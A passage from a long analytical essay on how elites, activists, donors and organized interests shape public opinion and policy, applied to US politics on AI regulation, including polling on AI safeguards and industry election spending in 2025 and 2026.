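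The result is more complicated when Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first. An evenly split public is then a risk for the ruling elite, because the rival can win it over just as easily. The ruling elite may prefer to build a majority just large enough that reversing it would not be worth the effort for the rival, which is about 70% support in the example. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock", and it leaves the public more united than an even split would.

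If AI cut the cost from 25*x*² to 4*x*², however, a rival could afford to shift half the public, and only near-unanimous public agreement would deter it. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions for a long contest, public opinion returns to an even split when persuasion is very cheap, while broad agreement can last when persuasion is expensive.

Kunievsky has not tested the model against data, and nobody has shown that a government deliberately keeps its public divided for this reason. "Polarization" in the model means only an even split, so a country whose two halves disagree politely counts as fully polarized. In the model, only the elite in power can persuade, citizens never resent manipulation, and division never leads to violence or paralysis. The episodes of resistance above suggest that how hard it is to persuade people varies greatly by issue, and AI may not make it much easier where people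 have strong beliefs.

In the model, the elite's incentive to divide the public also depends on its expecting to change its mind. A ruler with one fixed goal and a supportive majority would have no such incentive, so a fanatic might prefer a public that agreed with him.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

AI is new and technical, so leaders should have unusual influence over what their supporters think about it. For some time, though, they gave few clear cues. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 17 Republican governors opposed a provision that would have restricted state regulation of AI, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans answered "about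 the same", far more agreement than on other issues.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in 2022 and 2023 Republican local officials were already less supportive than Democratic ones of regulating AI, including its use in hiring and criminal sentencing.

Among voters, general worry about AI first became less partisan. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. That fall is consistent with Republicans responding to Trump's enthusiasm for AI. Trump's return to office cannot explain most of the Democratic rise, which happened while Joe Biden was president.

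Opinions of AI companies give a stronger hint that the public takes cues from political leaders. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of only 1 point. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages, which could lower their opinion of OpenAI without any cue from leaders.

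The party gap in 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on the question pollsters asked. The table draws on six polls or reports of polls: Anderson and Bishop, *Trump and AI* (2026), Fox News (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

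| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |
| Would coordinate with other countries on AI | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Want government review of the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | Miami Herald |
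| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Want a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Want mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |

The polls used different samples and wording, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the parties is widest when a question mentions Trump, other countries or trust in the United States, and narrowest when it describes a specific safeguard. Even similar proposals can produce different gaps. Support for government review of models differed by 12 points between the parties, while support for mandatory safety tests did not differ. Voters seem to disagree more about who should control AI than about the need for safeguards.

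Competition with China could widen the division. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. But neither party has a clear advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small lead on handling the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead.

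Trump's cues have also been mixed. He has promoted the AI industry, but in 2026 he set up voluntary government testing of powerful models and signed a safety accord with the companies that build them. A Republican voter could cite him to support either speed or caution. If Republican leaders united against mandatory testing and Democratic leaders campaigned for it, Zaller's model predicts that the missing party gap on that question would appear, first among the voters who follow politics most closely.

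## Do activists, donors and primary voters push politicians to the extremes?

In the United States, local party activists and donors probably do push politicians away from the center, although researchers can rarely measure how far. The evidence that primary voters do the same is weak, although commentators blame them more often than activists or donors. General-election voters push politicians back toward the center, but less strongly than they did in 2000.

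Apart from large donors, most activists, donors and primary voters belong to the mass public. If the people who press politicians hardest hold unusual views, a politician could respond faithfully to public pressure and still take positions far from what most people want.

### Parties as coalitions of groups

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) treats parties as coalitions of groups that want particular policies, such as unions, churches, industries and activist movements. Many political scientists have instead assumed that ambitious politicians build parties to win elections, in which case parties should offer whatever most voters like. In the paper's theory, a group too small to win elections alone joins others whose demands don't conflict with its own. Together they look for candidates who will commit to all their demands, and help those candidates win the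 party's nomination. They focus on nominations because few people follow them closely, and because selecting a loyal politician is easier than lobbying a reluctant one later. In the general election, the coalition has to please voters only enough to win.

How much a coalition of interest groups can get depends on what voters notice. Suppose gun owners, churches and oil producers each want a law that only 40% of voters support. A candidate who campaigned for all three laws might lose. But if most voters hear only about guns, the coalition can give way on guns and still get the other two. Bawn and colleagues use "electoral blind spot" for the range within which voters can't tell that a party has departed from their wishes.

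McCarty and Schickler (2018) explain that this theory treats successful politicians mainly as reliable agents of the groups, whereas older theories put officeholders in charge. Donald Trump's nomination in 2016 is hard to explain with the group theory, because many Republican officials and donors opposed him and could not stop him. The theory doesn't require the groups to be extreme. Whether they are depends on who takes part in nominations and what those people want.

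### Primary voters

American parties choose most of their nominees in primary elections, and only about a fifth of eligible voters take part in a typical midterm primary. In a district that one party always wins, the primary is the only real contest. If primary voters hold extreme views, candidates have to please them.

Most primary voters don't seem to be much more extreme than their party's other supporters. In *On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates*, Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues (2020) combined official turnout records with five surveys from 2008 to 2014. They found that primary voters had much the same policy views and demographic profile as the party's other voters, whether or not the primary was open to people outside the party. Seth Hill reached the opposite conclusion in 2015, and it is still unclear why the findings differ.

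Primaries could also polarize politicians by making them afraid of losing, but *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress* (Hirano, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) found little evidence linking polarization in congressional votes to the introduction of primaries, turnout in them or the threat of a challenger. Fowler and Fu (2026) did find a tiny effect. They estimate that the gap between the parties would be about 1% smaller if members of Congress always voted as they do just after winning a primary. This may understate the influence of primaries, because a member who moved to the center right after winning one would look unprincipled and would eventually face the same voters again.

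Primary voters may also care more about issues than other partisans do. Burden and Kim's *Differing Voter Criteria and Primary Polarization* found that views on abortion and government spending predicted presidential votes more strongly among people who also voted in primaries. The differences for health insurance and aid to Black Americans pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Two Republicans might hold identical views on abortion, for example, but only the one who votes in primaries would abandon a candidate over it. This would give candidates a reason to stick to the party line even if primary voters' opinions were typical of their party. But the study covered presidential votes and approval, not how people chose between candidates in a primary.

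Reformers have often proposed letting more people vote in primaries. According to research that Burden and Kim review, politicians are just as polarized in states with open primaries as in states that admit only registered party members. California and Washington have gone further by putting all candidates on one primary ballot and sending the top two to the general election, whatever their parties. Alaska began sending the top four in 2022, and voters rank them in the general election. Fowler and Fu found that primaries had a weaker polarizing effect in states with nonpartisan systems, though the effect of primaries is only about 1% to begin with.

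A top-four primary could matter more by changing which candidates reach the general election. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican, lost her party's primary in 2010 and kept her seat only through a write-in campaign. In 2022, she and a more conservative Republican endorsed by Trump and the state party both advanced from the top-four primary, and Murkowski won the general election. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, involving a senator with a famous name in an unusual state.

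### Donors

Donors differ from other voters more clearly than primary voters do. In *Representing the Preferences of Donors, Partisans, and Voters in the US Senate* (2016), Michael Barber compared senators' positions with the survey responses of donors and voters. Senators were closer to their average donor than to any other group, including their party's supporters in their state. They were hardly closer to their state's average voter than if voters and senators had been paired at random. This doesn't establish that donations changed senators' positions, since donors can choose politicians who already agree with them.

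How donors differ from voters also depends on the issue. David Broockman and Neil Malhotra found in *What Do Partisan Donors Want?* (2020) that Republican donors were much more conservative than other Republicans on economic issues but closer to them on social ones. Democratic donors were more liberal than other Democrats on social issues but closer to them on economic ones. Donors in both parties were more favorable to globalization than their party's other supporters. A Republican politician who followed donors would therefore cut taxes and spending further than Republican voters wanted, but might not take a harder line on abortion.

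Small donations have not made donors more representative. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *The rise of small donors is mostly making politics worse*, the political scientists Ray La Raja and Zach Albert described small donors as just as advantaged, partisan and extreme as large ones. They also found that small donors are more impulsive and more likely to reward celebrities and politicians who break norms.

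It is less clear that extreme candidates raise more money. *Giving to the Extreme?* (Meisels, Clinton and Huber 2024) presented donors with hypothetical House candidates. Donors penalized candidates who were more moderate than themselves much more heavily than those who were more extreme. But they cared just as much about whether the race was close and how extreme the opponent was, so many would support a moderate in a close race against an extreme opponent.

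Companies tend to prefer moderates. Meisels (2025), in *Everything in moderation?*, found that moderate House nominees raised more than extreme ones from corporate political action committees, the funds through which companies support campaigns. Moderate and extreme nominees raised about the same from individuals. In a larger set of elections that includes state legislatures, companies and individuals both gave less to parties with extreme nominees, but the drop was much larger among companies. Overall, an extreme nominee reduced a party's share of the money in a race by about 7 percentage points in 2000 and 3.5 in 2022.

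The answer also depends on how researchers measure extremism. A common method infers candidates' ideology from who donates to them, which is a problem when the aim is to explain who attracts donations. In *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026) compared this method with measures based on roll-call votes and campaign websites, for House candidates from 2016 to 2024. Among candidates covered by all three measures, the donation-based measure suggested that extremists in both parties had more donors, while roll-call votes suggested that moderates did. The donation-based result reversed in a larger sample that included many candidates who were not in Congress, who look very extreme on that measure and usually raise less money. When the researchers combined all three measures, more extreme Democrats had more donors, but among Republicans the more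 moderate candidates did.

### Local party chairs

Party officials want to win, which gives them a reason to prefer moderates, so some scholars have proposed giving party organizations more power over nominations. In *Why Local Party Leaders Don't Support Nominating Centrists*, Broockman, Carnes and colleagues (2021) tested whether county party chairs would use that power to support moderates. They contacted 6,219 chairs in 2013, and 1,118 responded. Nearly half of the respondents said they played a very important role in recruiting or supporting primary candidates for the state legislature or the US House.

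Each chair read descriptions of two people considering a run for an open seat and chose which one to encourage. The survey randomly assigned each candidate's sex, job, party experience, talents and ideology, so if chairs preferred extreme candidates, it could not be simply because those candidates were better speakers, for example. The survey described each candidate's ideology relative to the party's typical voter in the county. A Republican could be similar to that voter, more liberal (a centrist) or more conservative (an extremist).

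Chairs in both parties most preferred candidates who resembled their party's typical voter. When they had to choose between a centrist and an extremist, 63% of Democratic chairs and 91% of Republican chairs chose the extremist. The pattern was similar in closely divided counties, where a bad choice could lose the party the seat.

Many chairs didn't think an extremist would hurt their party's chances of winning. Three quarters of Republican chairs who faced this choice expected the extremist to be more likely to win the general election, while Democratic chairs saw no clear difference. Chairs in both parties also overestimated how conservative voters in their counties were, Republicans by more than 10 percentage points. Broockman and colleagues suspect that activists give chairs a distorted picture of the public and that chairs rarely have good polling to correct it. Some chairs may instead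 have convinced themselves that the candidate they liked could win. State and national leaders have better information, and other studies suggest they favor moderates more often.

### The penalty for extreme nominees

If the chairs were right about voters, extreme nominees would do at least as well as moderates in general elections. Comparing their results directly would be misleading, because parties may nominate extremists in districts where the party is already strong or has no hope of winning. Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, addressed this problem by studying very close House primaries between a relatively extreme candidate and a more moderate one.

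Hall estimated that nominating an extremist between 1980 and 2010 lowered a party's share of the November vote by 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. In districts that were safe for the party, however, its chance of winning hardly changed. The estimates come from comparing districts where the extremist barely won the primary, for example by 50.5% to 49.5%, with districts where the extremist barely lost. Luck could easily have reversed such close results, so the two groups of districts should be similar on average. If the party then does worse in November where the extremist won, the nominee is the likely reason.

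Those estimates now look too high. In *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'*, Hall and Thompson (2025) withdrew their support for a later study that had found a large penalty in 2006 to 2014, after the political scientist Adam Bonica alerted them to a problem with the districts. Where extremists narrowly won the primary, their party had done about 6 to 12 points worse in the previous presidential election than where moderates narrowly won. The extremists therefore started from a weaker position, and there were too few close primaries for such chance differences to even out. Hall and Thompson found no similar problem before 2006. Using elections from 1980 to 2012 and adjusting for the presidential vote, they put the penalty at about 4 to 5 points, which is still enough to turn a 52–48 win into a loss.

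They also warn that close primaries are too rare to show whether the penalty has changed over time. Studies of all contested elections are better suited to this, and they suggest that the penalty has shrunk. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) describes research on state legislatures in which ideology affected the vote half as much in 2020 as in 2000. Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Kistner found that in House elections from 1980 to 2016, challengers gained less and less from being moderate, while incumbents continued to benefit. According to Split Ticket's *Moderation and Electoral Overperformance* (2022), Christopher Warshaw estimates the penalty for extreme House incumbents at between 1.1 and 2.3 points, smaller than it used to be.

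Canes-Wrone and Kistner point out that voters know more about incumbents than about challengers. Local news coverage of congressional races has declined, which makes challengers' positions even harder to learn. In the group theory's terms, voters' blind spot has grown, so a coalition can now nominate a more extreme challenger with less risk of losing. Stronger party loyalty would also reduce that risk, even among well-informed voters, if they preferred an extremist from their own party to a moderate from the other.

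### Who decides to run

Some politicians are already extreme when they decide to run. Andrew Hall's *Who Wants to Run?* (2019) argues that polarization depends heavily on who is willing to be a candidate. Running for Congress takes months of fundraising and exposes a candidate's private life to the press. People accept this partly for the rewards of office and partly to keep the other side out. Extremists have more to lose from the other side's policies, so they are more willing to run despite these burdens.

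Suppose a campaign takes 4 units of money and effort, the chance of winning is one half, and holding office is worth 5 units. Keeping the other party out is worth another 2 to a moderate and 6 to an extremist. The moderate can expect a benefit of 3.5 from running, which is less than the 4 units the campaign takes, and so does not run. The extremist can expect 5.5 and runs. If holding office were worth 8, both would run. Hall thinks the burdens of running have grown and the rewards of office have fallen, which discourages moderates first.

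General-election voters can do little to reduce extremism if both parties' candidates are far from the center. Hall and Snyder found that extreme candidates for Congress did slightly better than moderates in primaries and worse in general elections, and that these effects roughly canceled out. Elections therefore did not favor extremists among the candidates who ran, and the winners were, if anything, slightly more moderate than the losers. But when party chairs help decide who runs, activists may have shaped the field before anyone votes.

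### Organized pressure and public opinion on AI

The people who donate, volunteer and recruit candidates are a small, unusually ideological part of the public. A senator who hears mostly from them could badly misjudge what other voters want from AI policy. A senator with accurate polls might still side with them, because few voters will learn how the senator voted on the details of a bill. For example, most voters in both parties want mandatory safety tests for AI, but a law could satisfy many of them while leaving companies to design the tests. Groups that care about those details, including the AI industry, which now spends heavily on campaigns, could get much of what they want without changing public opinion.

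## Does policy follow ordinary citizens, the affluent or organized interests?

In the United States, policy follows both public opinion and organized interests, though neither closely. Researchers have not settled whether it follows affluent citizens more than middle-income citizens. A famous study concluded that ordinary citizens have almost no influence of their own, but middle-income and affluent Americans agree so often that its data probably can't support that conclusion.

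The dispute is about policy responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when a group's preferences change. This differs from how often a group gets what it wants, because a group with no influence can still get what it wants as long as the people with influence happen to share its views.

### Gilens and Page's study

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002. Each asked whether people favored a specific change in federal policy, such as giving the president a line-item veto. Gilens then checked whether the change happened within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page used these data to compare the influence of three groups:

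- Middle-income citizens, meaning people at the midpoint of the income distribution.
- Affluent citizens, meaning people at the 90th percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page used them as a stand-in for the economic elite.
- Interest groups. Gilens and Page counted how many of 43 powerful organizations and industries were on each side, and used logarithms so that a second ally counted for more than an eleventh.

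They first tested how well each group's preferences alone predicted policy, then put all three groups' preferences into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant. Each coefficient is roughly the change in a policy's chance of adoption when a group moves from the strongest opposition in the data to the strongest support.

| Group | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two groups |
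|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When the other groups were neutral, a policy that 20% of affluent citizens favored had an 18% chance of adoption, and one that 80% favored had a 45% chance. The chance was about 30% no matter how many middle-income citizens favored the policy. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence.

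Even when the affluent and interest groups both strongly supported a policy change, it happened only 56% of the time. The preferences of ordinary citizens, the affluent and interest groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

### Why agreement makes influence hard to measure

An invented example shows how the coefficient for middle-income citizens can fall to zero. Suppose Congress considers 200 proposals and always does what the rich want. Rich and middle-income citizens both favor 90 of the proposals and both oppose another 90. Only the rich favor another 10, and only middle-income citizens favor the last 10.

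Of the 100 proposals that the middle favors, 90 pass, compared with 10 of the 100 it opposes. Every proposal that the rich favor passes, whether or not the middle agrees, so a regression that includes both groups would give the rich a coefficient of 1 and the middle a coefficient of 0. But because the middle gets its way on 180 of the 200 proposals, anyone who looked only at its opinions would think it had great influence.

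The 180 agreements don't show which group has influence, so the result depends entirely on the other 20 cases. If the middle had won half of those (five of each kind), both coefficients would be 0.5, so changing 10 of the 200 outcomes would turn complete domination into equal influence.

In Gilens's data, the correlation between middle-income and affluent support was 0.94. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey errors that affected both groups and used a corrected figure of 0.78. Omar Bashir used simulations to test whether their method could miss real influence when preferences were so similar. He found that even if the true coefficient for the middle-income group were about 0.4, the method would put it near zero more than 20% of the time. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of his simulated datasets, and that those happened to understate the group's influence. Without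 that filter and another step that shrank the coefficients, the method put the coefficient near zero less than 1% of the time. Gilens had the stronger argument, but the exchange didn't settle whether the correction for survey error was right.

### How often do the affluent win?

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took a simpler approach to the same 1,779 policies and counted who won when the two groups disagreed. Majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. In the 185 disagreements, the affluent won 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

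The affluent were more successful than the middle at getting new policies passed. Policies that only the affluent favored passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for policies that only the middle favored. The affluent won some liberal policies, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486, but in 22 years the middle never won a conservative policy that the affluent opposed. The poor did somewhat worse than either group, mostly because the other two blocked policies the poor wanted.

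These counts undermine the popular version of the finding, that ordinary Americans nearly always lose to richer ones. They don't directly contradict the regression, which uses the size of each group's support as well as which side its majority was on. Branham and colleagues found that even when both majorities agreed, the outcome was about 10 percentage points more likely to go the way the affluent leaned relative to the middle.

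In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns went further, arguing that even where the two groups' levels of support differ, they tend to rank policies in the same order. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens stressed in a reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), that agreeing with a policy is different from influencing it. This distinction matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, because a majority that gets its way only when richer people agree with it has no protection when they stop agreeing.

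### A flaw in comparing disagreements

Gilens had also tried to get around the problem of agreement by studying only policies on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Many researchers copied this approach, but Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* that it produces false results.

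A reader's comment on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), gives a simple illustration. Imagine four policies:

| Policy | Poor in favor | Rich in favor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 80% |

Suppose politicians give both groups equal weight, so that a policy's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. Policies B and C then each have a 50% chance. A researcher who drops A and D because the groups agree on them will see that the poor's support is 30% for one remaining policy and 70% for the other, with no effect on the chance of passing, and will conclude that politicians ignore the poor.

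In this example, the rich would seem to have no influence either. But in the real data, policies that the rich like more than other people do are more likely to pass at any given level of support, perhaps because business groups or politicians also favor them. Suppose this raises B's chance of passing from 50% to 60% and lowers C's from 50% to 40%. Support from the rich then seems to help a policy and support from the poor seems to hurt it, even though politicians still give both groups equal weight.

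Enns simulated data in which the poorest and the affluent had equal influence. Applied to these data, Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found. When Enns adjusted the real data for the affluent's initial advantage, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The unadjusted method also implies, implausibly, that Congress ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades.

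Enns doesn't conclude that ordinary and affluent citizens have equal influence, because their preferences are too similar for these data to settle the question. In further simulations, the adjusted method found that both groups mattered even when only one did. He thinks the data can support a comparison between the public as a whole and interest groups. Both predict policy, and the coefficient is slightly larger for the public (3.11) than for business groups (2.37), though the difference is not statistically significant.

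Gelman asked Enns how much this changes the political conclusion, since policies that the affluent support more than the poor do are still more likely to pass. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent, because the pattern includes policies that they overwhelmingly opposed. For example, 24% of the affluent and 12% of the poor supported supplying weapons to Communist China in 1981. The objection is reasonable, but something makes these policies more likely to pass, and Enns accepts that it could be business lobbies or the very rich.

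Neither side's data include the very rich. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn as much as Gilens's "affluent" family. The founder of an AI company may be worth thousands of times as much as they are. The data also leave out proposals that never became prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, so they can't measure the power to keep an issue off the agenda.

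### Parties, donors and other countries

Studies of how legislators vote reach mixed conclusions. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent. When rich and poor constituents disagreed, a senator's party mattered more. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) found that legislators' votes became more responsive to the wealthy after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which loosened limits on political spending. The share of campaign money from the top 1% of donors grew 2.7 times. Votes shifted most on fiscal bills and bills that divided richer from poorer people. This suggests that money influences votes, though American politics changed in other ways after 2010.

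Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to the Netherlands and Norway also found that policy followed the affluent much more than other groups. Private money plays a smaller part in politics there, so if those findings are right, campaign donations can't be the whole explanation. But Enns's criticism applies to studies that examined only policies on which groups disagreed. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen instead compared government spending in advanced democracies with the economic interests of each income group. They found that taxes and benefits mostly served the middle class, and that this hadn't changed as inequality rose.

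Reviews of the wider literature have not produced an agreed estimate of the gap. Enns cites research, including a 2024 systematic review by Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard, in which the result varies with the place, the party in power and the policy. Sometimes policy is closest to what middle-income or even poor people want.

### When leaders misread the public

Politicians who want to follow public opinion can misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate support for various policies in their districts. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. One probable reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators.

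Unelected elites make a different mistake, which is to overestimate how much the public agrees with them. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas described a survey he conducted with Timothy LaPira of officials, lobbyists, lawyers, journalists and others. Respondents overestimated public support for policies they strongly favored by about 12 percentage points, and underestimated support for policies they strongly opposed by about the same amount. The error was similar across parties and professions. Furnas suggests that elected officials at least hear from constituents, even if the ones who call are unrepresentative, while lobbyists and civil servants mostly do not.

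On foreign policy, elites exaggerate how much the public disagrees with them. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites estimated public opinion on 24 questions, on topics such as trade, NATO and sending weapons to Ukraine. Their estimates had almost no correlation with actual opinion (0.06). They consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and even those who personally supported an internationalist policy underestimated its popularity.

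In an experiment, researchers described a possible American military intervention and told people that NATO either supported or opposed it. NATO's support raised public approval by 19 points, but elites expected a rise of only 4. Elites who most strongly stereotyped the public as isolationist made the largest errors, and elites as a whole were worse than the public at guessing what the public thought.

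These errors can affect decisions even when leaders try to follow public opinion. Kertzer and colleagues cite research arguing that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because it expected public support to collapse, although polls at the time showed more willingness to stay than it assumed. An official who makes the same mistake about AI might reject an international agreement as politically impossible without checking whether the public supports it. If Furnas's pattern holds, an executive who is enthusiastic about AI will tend to overestimate how many people share that enthusiasm.

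### What Americans want from AI policy

Most Americans want more caution about AI, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In another survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe.

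The Gallup question is better evidence because it includes a drawback and comes from an organization with less at stake. But the only drawback it includes is delay, not a lead for China, higher prices or the loss of a product people use. Someone who supports safety rules in general might also oppose a particular licensing law, so these majorities are a weak guide to what voters would think of an actual bill.

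AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, but many also want stronger regulation. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. As in Gilens's data, this overlap would make it hard to know whether a government that regulated AI more strictly was responding to experts or voters.

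### What the government did

Companies that wanted preemption, the use of federal law to override state law, have so far mostly lost. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision almost unanimously. Supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill in December, and Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still want Congress to act. The Great American AI Act, with its three-year limit, is a more modest attempt.

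Public opinion may have helped to defeat the ten-year ban, but the ban also had powerful opponents. Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and Anthropic opposed the ban, while other AI companies wanted federal preemption. A senator could have voted against it for any of these reasons.

The government has chosen voluntary commitments on safety testing. According to Reuters, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until December 31 to form their safety teams and hire auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord goes some way toward the mandatory tests that most voters in both parties want, but no law compels the companies to comply, which is the arrangement companies usually prefer.

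In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

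The lack of a mandatory testing law is what one would expect from a system that makes any law hard to pass, whether or not the industry has special influence. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public supported happened only 43% of the time within four years, and Congress has had much less time than that to act on the 2025 polls. The difficulty of passing laws also hurts the industry when it needs a new one, as it does on preemption.

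### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry has tried to influence policy by spending on elections, and its money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation, though not equally. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised about $125 million that year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

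Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Its advertisements attacked him over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for immigration authorities. This is a sensible tactic for a group whose views on regulation are unpopular, and it makes election results hard to interpret, because a candidate can lose because of AI industry money without voters having rejected his or her views on AI.

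The success rate of each group's candidates is also a poor measure of influence, since a group can raise it by backing people who were going to win anyway. The spending may matter more because of how it affects politicians who were never targets. A legislator who expects a multimillion-dollar campaign against anyone who sponsors a safety bill may decide not to sponsor one. There would then be no vote, and the case would never appear in data like Gilens's.

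AI policy offers only a handful of decisions so far, and several of them overlap. Even with 1,779 policies, Gilens couldn't separate the influence of two income groups. A case in which the industry wants a new law and most voters oppose it would be more informative. If Congress overrode state AI laws without imposing comparable federal rules, it would be acting against the preference for regulation that polls have found in both parties, and the usual difficulty of passing laws could not explain the outcome. Another failed attempt to override state laws would reveal less, because most proposals fail.

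## Are elites more committed to tolerance and democratic rules than the public?

In surveys, political elites usually express more support than the public for free speech, minority rights and fair elections. But elites become more willing to bend the rules when doing so would help their own party, and this increase is about as large as it is among ordinary people. Attacks on democratic rules also tend to start with leaders.

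Democratic elitism is the theory that elites are more committed than the public to civil liberties and democratic rules, and so protect both. If the theory is right, it gives one reason to leave decisions about advanced AI to a few leaders, who would be less likely than voters to use AI against an unpopular minority or a rival party.

### The classic surveys

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer published the best-known early study, *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*, in 1955. Interviewers questioned about 5,000 members of the public and 1,500 community leaders in the summer of 1954, around the time of the Senate hearings on Joseph McCarthy's dispute with the US Army. The leaders included mayors, union presidents and American Legion commanders. They held 14 kinds of position in cities of 10,000 to 150,000 people, according to the data archive's entry for the *Communism, Conformity, and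 Civil Liberties Study, 1954*.

The Harvard Crimson reported that about twice as many leaders as ordinary citizens would allow a public speech against churches or religion, and the ratio was similar for a speech by an admitted Communist. Leaders were more tolerant on almost every question, but Blum and Kalven (1956), in *The Art of Opinion Research*, noted some exceptions. Lawyers were harsher than the public toward people who refused to testify about their friends, and 11% of leaders thought Communists were especially likely to be Jewish, compared with 5% of the public.

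Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether people who support democracy in general also support it in particular cases. They interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general principles, such as that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions. But the voters did not reach 90% agreement on any of ten specific statements, such as that a Communist who legally won the mayor's office should not be allowed to take it. Most gave the undemocratic answer on four of the ten in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee.

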